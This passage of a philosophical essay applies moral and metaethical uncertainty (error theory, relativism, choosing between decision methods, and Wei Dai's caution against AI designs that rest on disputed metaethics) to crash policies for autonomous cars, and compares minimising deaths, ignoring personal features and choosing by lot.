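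The zeros misrepresent error theory, though, because they imply that the two options are equally good, while an error theorist denies that either has any moral value. If the official wrote "undefined" instead of 0, she couldn't calculate either total. She should therefore leave error theory out of the calculation, which gives the same ranking as using zeros.

Error theory can affect the choice in one case, when the values in the table cover reasons of every kind. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that moral reasons are not the only ones that bear on what an AI system should do. Even if error theory is true, the official still has non-moral reasons, such as a wish to avoid the outcry when a car kills a child. Suppose this wish makes staying on course worth −3 in the last row, and the other rows already allow for it. The total for staying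 on course then falls to −7.55, just below the −7.50 for swerving, so including error theory changes the choice to swerving.

### Doubt about the methods

The official may also be unsure which method is right, then unsure how to choose between methods, and so on. Sepielli (2018), in *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, treats this regress as one of the most serious worries about handling moral doubt like factual doubt, along with comparing values and using probabilities for moral claims.

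MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can be uncertain at any level without being uncertain at every level at once. If she doubts the moral theories but not the method for handling that doubt, she should follow the method. If she doubts the method but not her way of choosing between methods, she should follow her way of choosing. People soon run out of levels they can understand. Any approach has to stop somewhere, because even "deal with your doubt however you see fit" is a rule that applies to people who don't accept it.

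This is a reasonable answer for one person, but two officials may settle on different methods. One who trusts averaging will keep the car on course, while one who trusts the most likely theory will make it swerve. Barrett and Schmidt (2021), in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, contrast theories of what a morally uncertain individual should do with theories of how a society should deal with reasonable disagreement. The credences in the table are one official's, and people who don't share them may ask why public policy should depend on them.

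She could replace them with the share of citizens who hold each view. But if 40% of citizens accept the youth theory, that doesn't mean the theory has a 40% chance of being true. With these shares, the sum would be a way of dividing influence between people, and it would need the same defence as any other voting system.

### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai suggests a way to avoid some of these calculations. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), he writes about the design of advanced AI, not cars, and compares it with cryptography. As an intern, he had to test a random number generator that a colleague had invented, and he quickly broke it despite having no experience in that area. Cryptographers learn from such cases not to use their own inventions until others have tried hard to break them. Philosophers are seldom refuted so clearly, so they can stay overconfident for longer.

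Dai objects to building highly consequential systems that depend on a disputed idea in metaethics, though he isn't against new ideas in the field. If moral realism is true, he thinks, an AI that follows human values is aiming at the wrong thing and should look for moral truths instead. But an AI designed to look for them would be disastrous if there are none. He therefore suggests that designers avoid relying on controversial philosophy where they can, and explain, for each plausible position that people hold, why the outcome would be good or at least acceptable if that position were true.

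One reader objected that cryptographers can use well-tested algorithms, whereas every metaethical theory has known faults. Dai had already conceded that philosophy has no comparable set of tested methods, and his comparison is mainly about overconfidence. The objection does show why his test requires an explanation under every view, since no single view is reliable enough to use alone.

The test suits crash policies fairly well. A car makes a narrow range of decisions, so an official can go through the views one at a time, and she doesn't need to assign an exact probability to each view. She still has to decide which views are plausible and what counts as acceptable. Pölzler, who thought officials unsure about relativism should also consider practical consequences, would probably want her to weigh those consequences as well.

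### Three policies under the test

If error theory is true, no crash policy is morally wrong. Expressivism doesn't rule out any policy either, although an official who accepts it should check that she can endorse her policy consistently, whoever the victims are. If relativism is true, any policy that most people in the society think is wrong is wrong, so the official can't be sure a policy is acceptable without asking them. An official who accepts realism needs a further view about which acts are right before she can judge a policy, and one who accepts constructivism needs a view about what people would accept under fair conditions.

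The first policy is to minimise deaths. A realist who thinks that only the number of deaths matters can accept it. But if people have rights of way that can't be overridden to save more lives, killing one lawful pedestrian to save two people who crossed illegally is a serious wrong. A constructivist could accept the policy if it made everyone safer, but people who usually cross the road alone might be in more danger than before. The policy also doesn't settle the case of the boy and the adult.

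The second is to ignore personal features, as German law requires when a car must endanger one life or another. A realist who counts years of life will think this is a mistake, but by the earlier figures it is a smaller mistake than letting the cars approach crosswalks too fast. A constructivist might accept the policy because it treats everyone alike, or reject it because everyone starts life as a child and would benefit from a rule that protected children. Ignoring age also doesn't determine whom the car should hit.

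The third option is to choose by lot, giving the boy and the adult an equal chance. On each view in the table, its value is halfway between those of the other two options, so its expected value is −7.375 and can never be higher than both of theirs. But choosing by lot limits how badly the official can go wrong on any one view. The following table shows how far each option falls short of the best one on each view.

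| View | Stay on course | Swerve | Choose by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theory that gives weight to youth | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A theory of rights of way | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Relativism, where the local majority would spare the boy | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Choosing at random between the two sides would be indefensible if one person were in danger on one side and thirty on the other, because the car would kill the thirty half of the time. Random choice is plausible only when the numbers are equal. Even then, pedestrians could no longer rely on the signal, and someone who thinks the adult has an absolute right not to be hit will still object, even if the car violates that right only half of the time.

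A policy of ignoring personal features comes closest to passing, at least where the local majority doesn't insist on sparing children. Under most views that oppose it, the loss can still count as limited, since somebody dies whatever the car does. But the official still has to specify what the car should do, perhaps stay on course or draw lots. Staying on course falls short by 4 points on the youth theory, and drawing lots falls short by 3.5 on the theory of rights of way. To say which shortfall is more acceptable, she would again have to compare values across theories.
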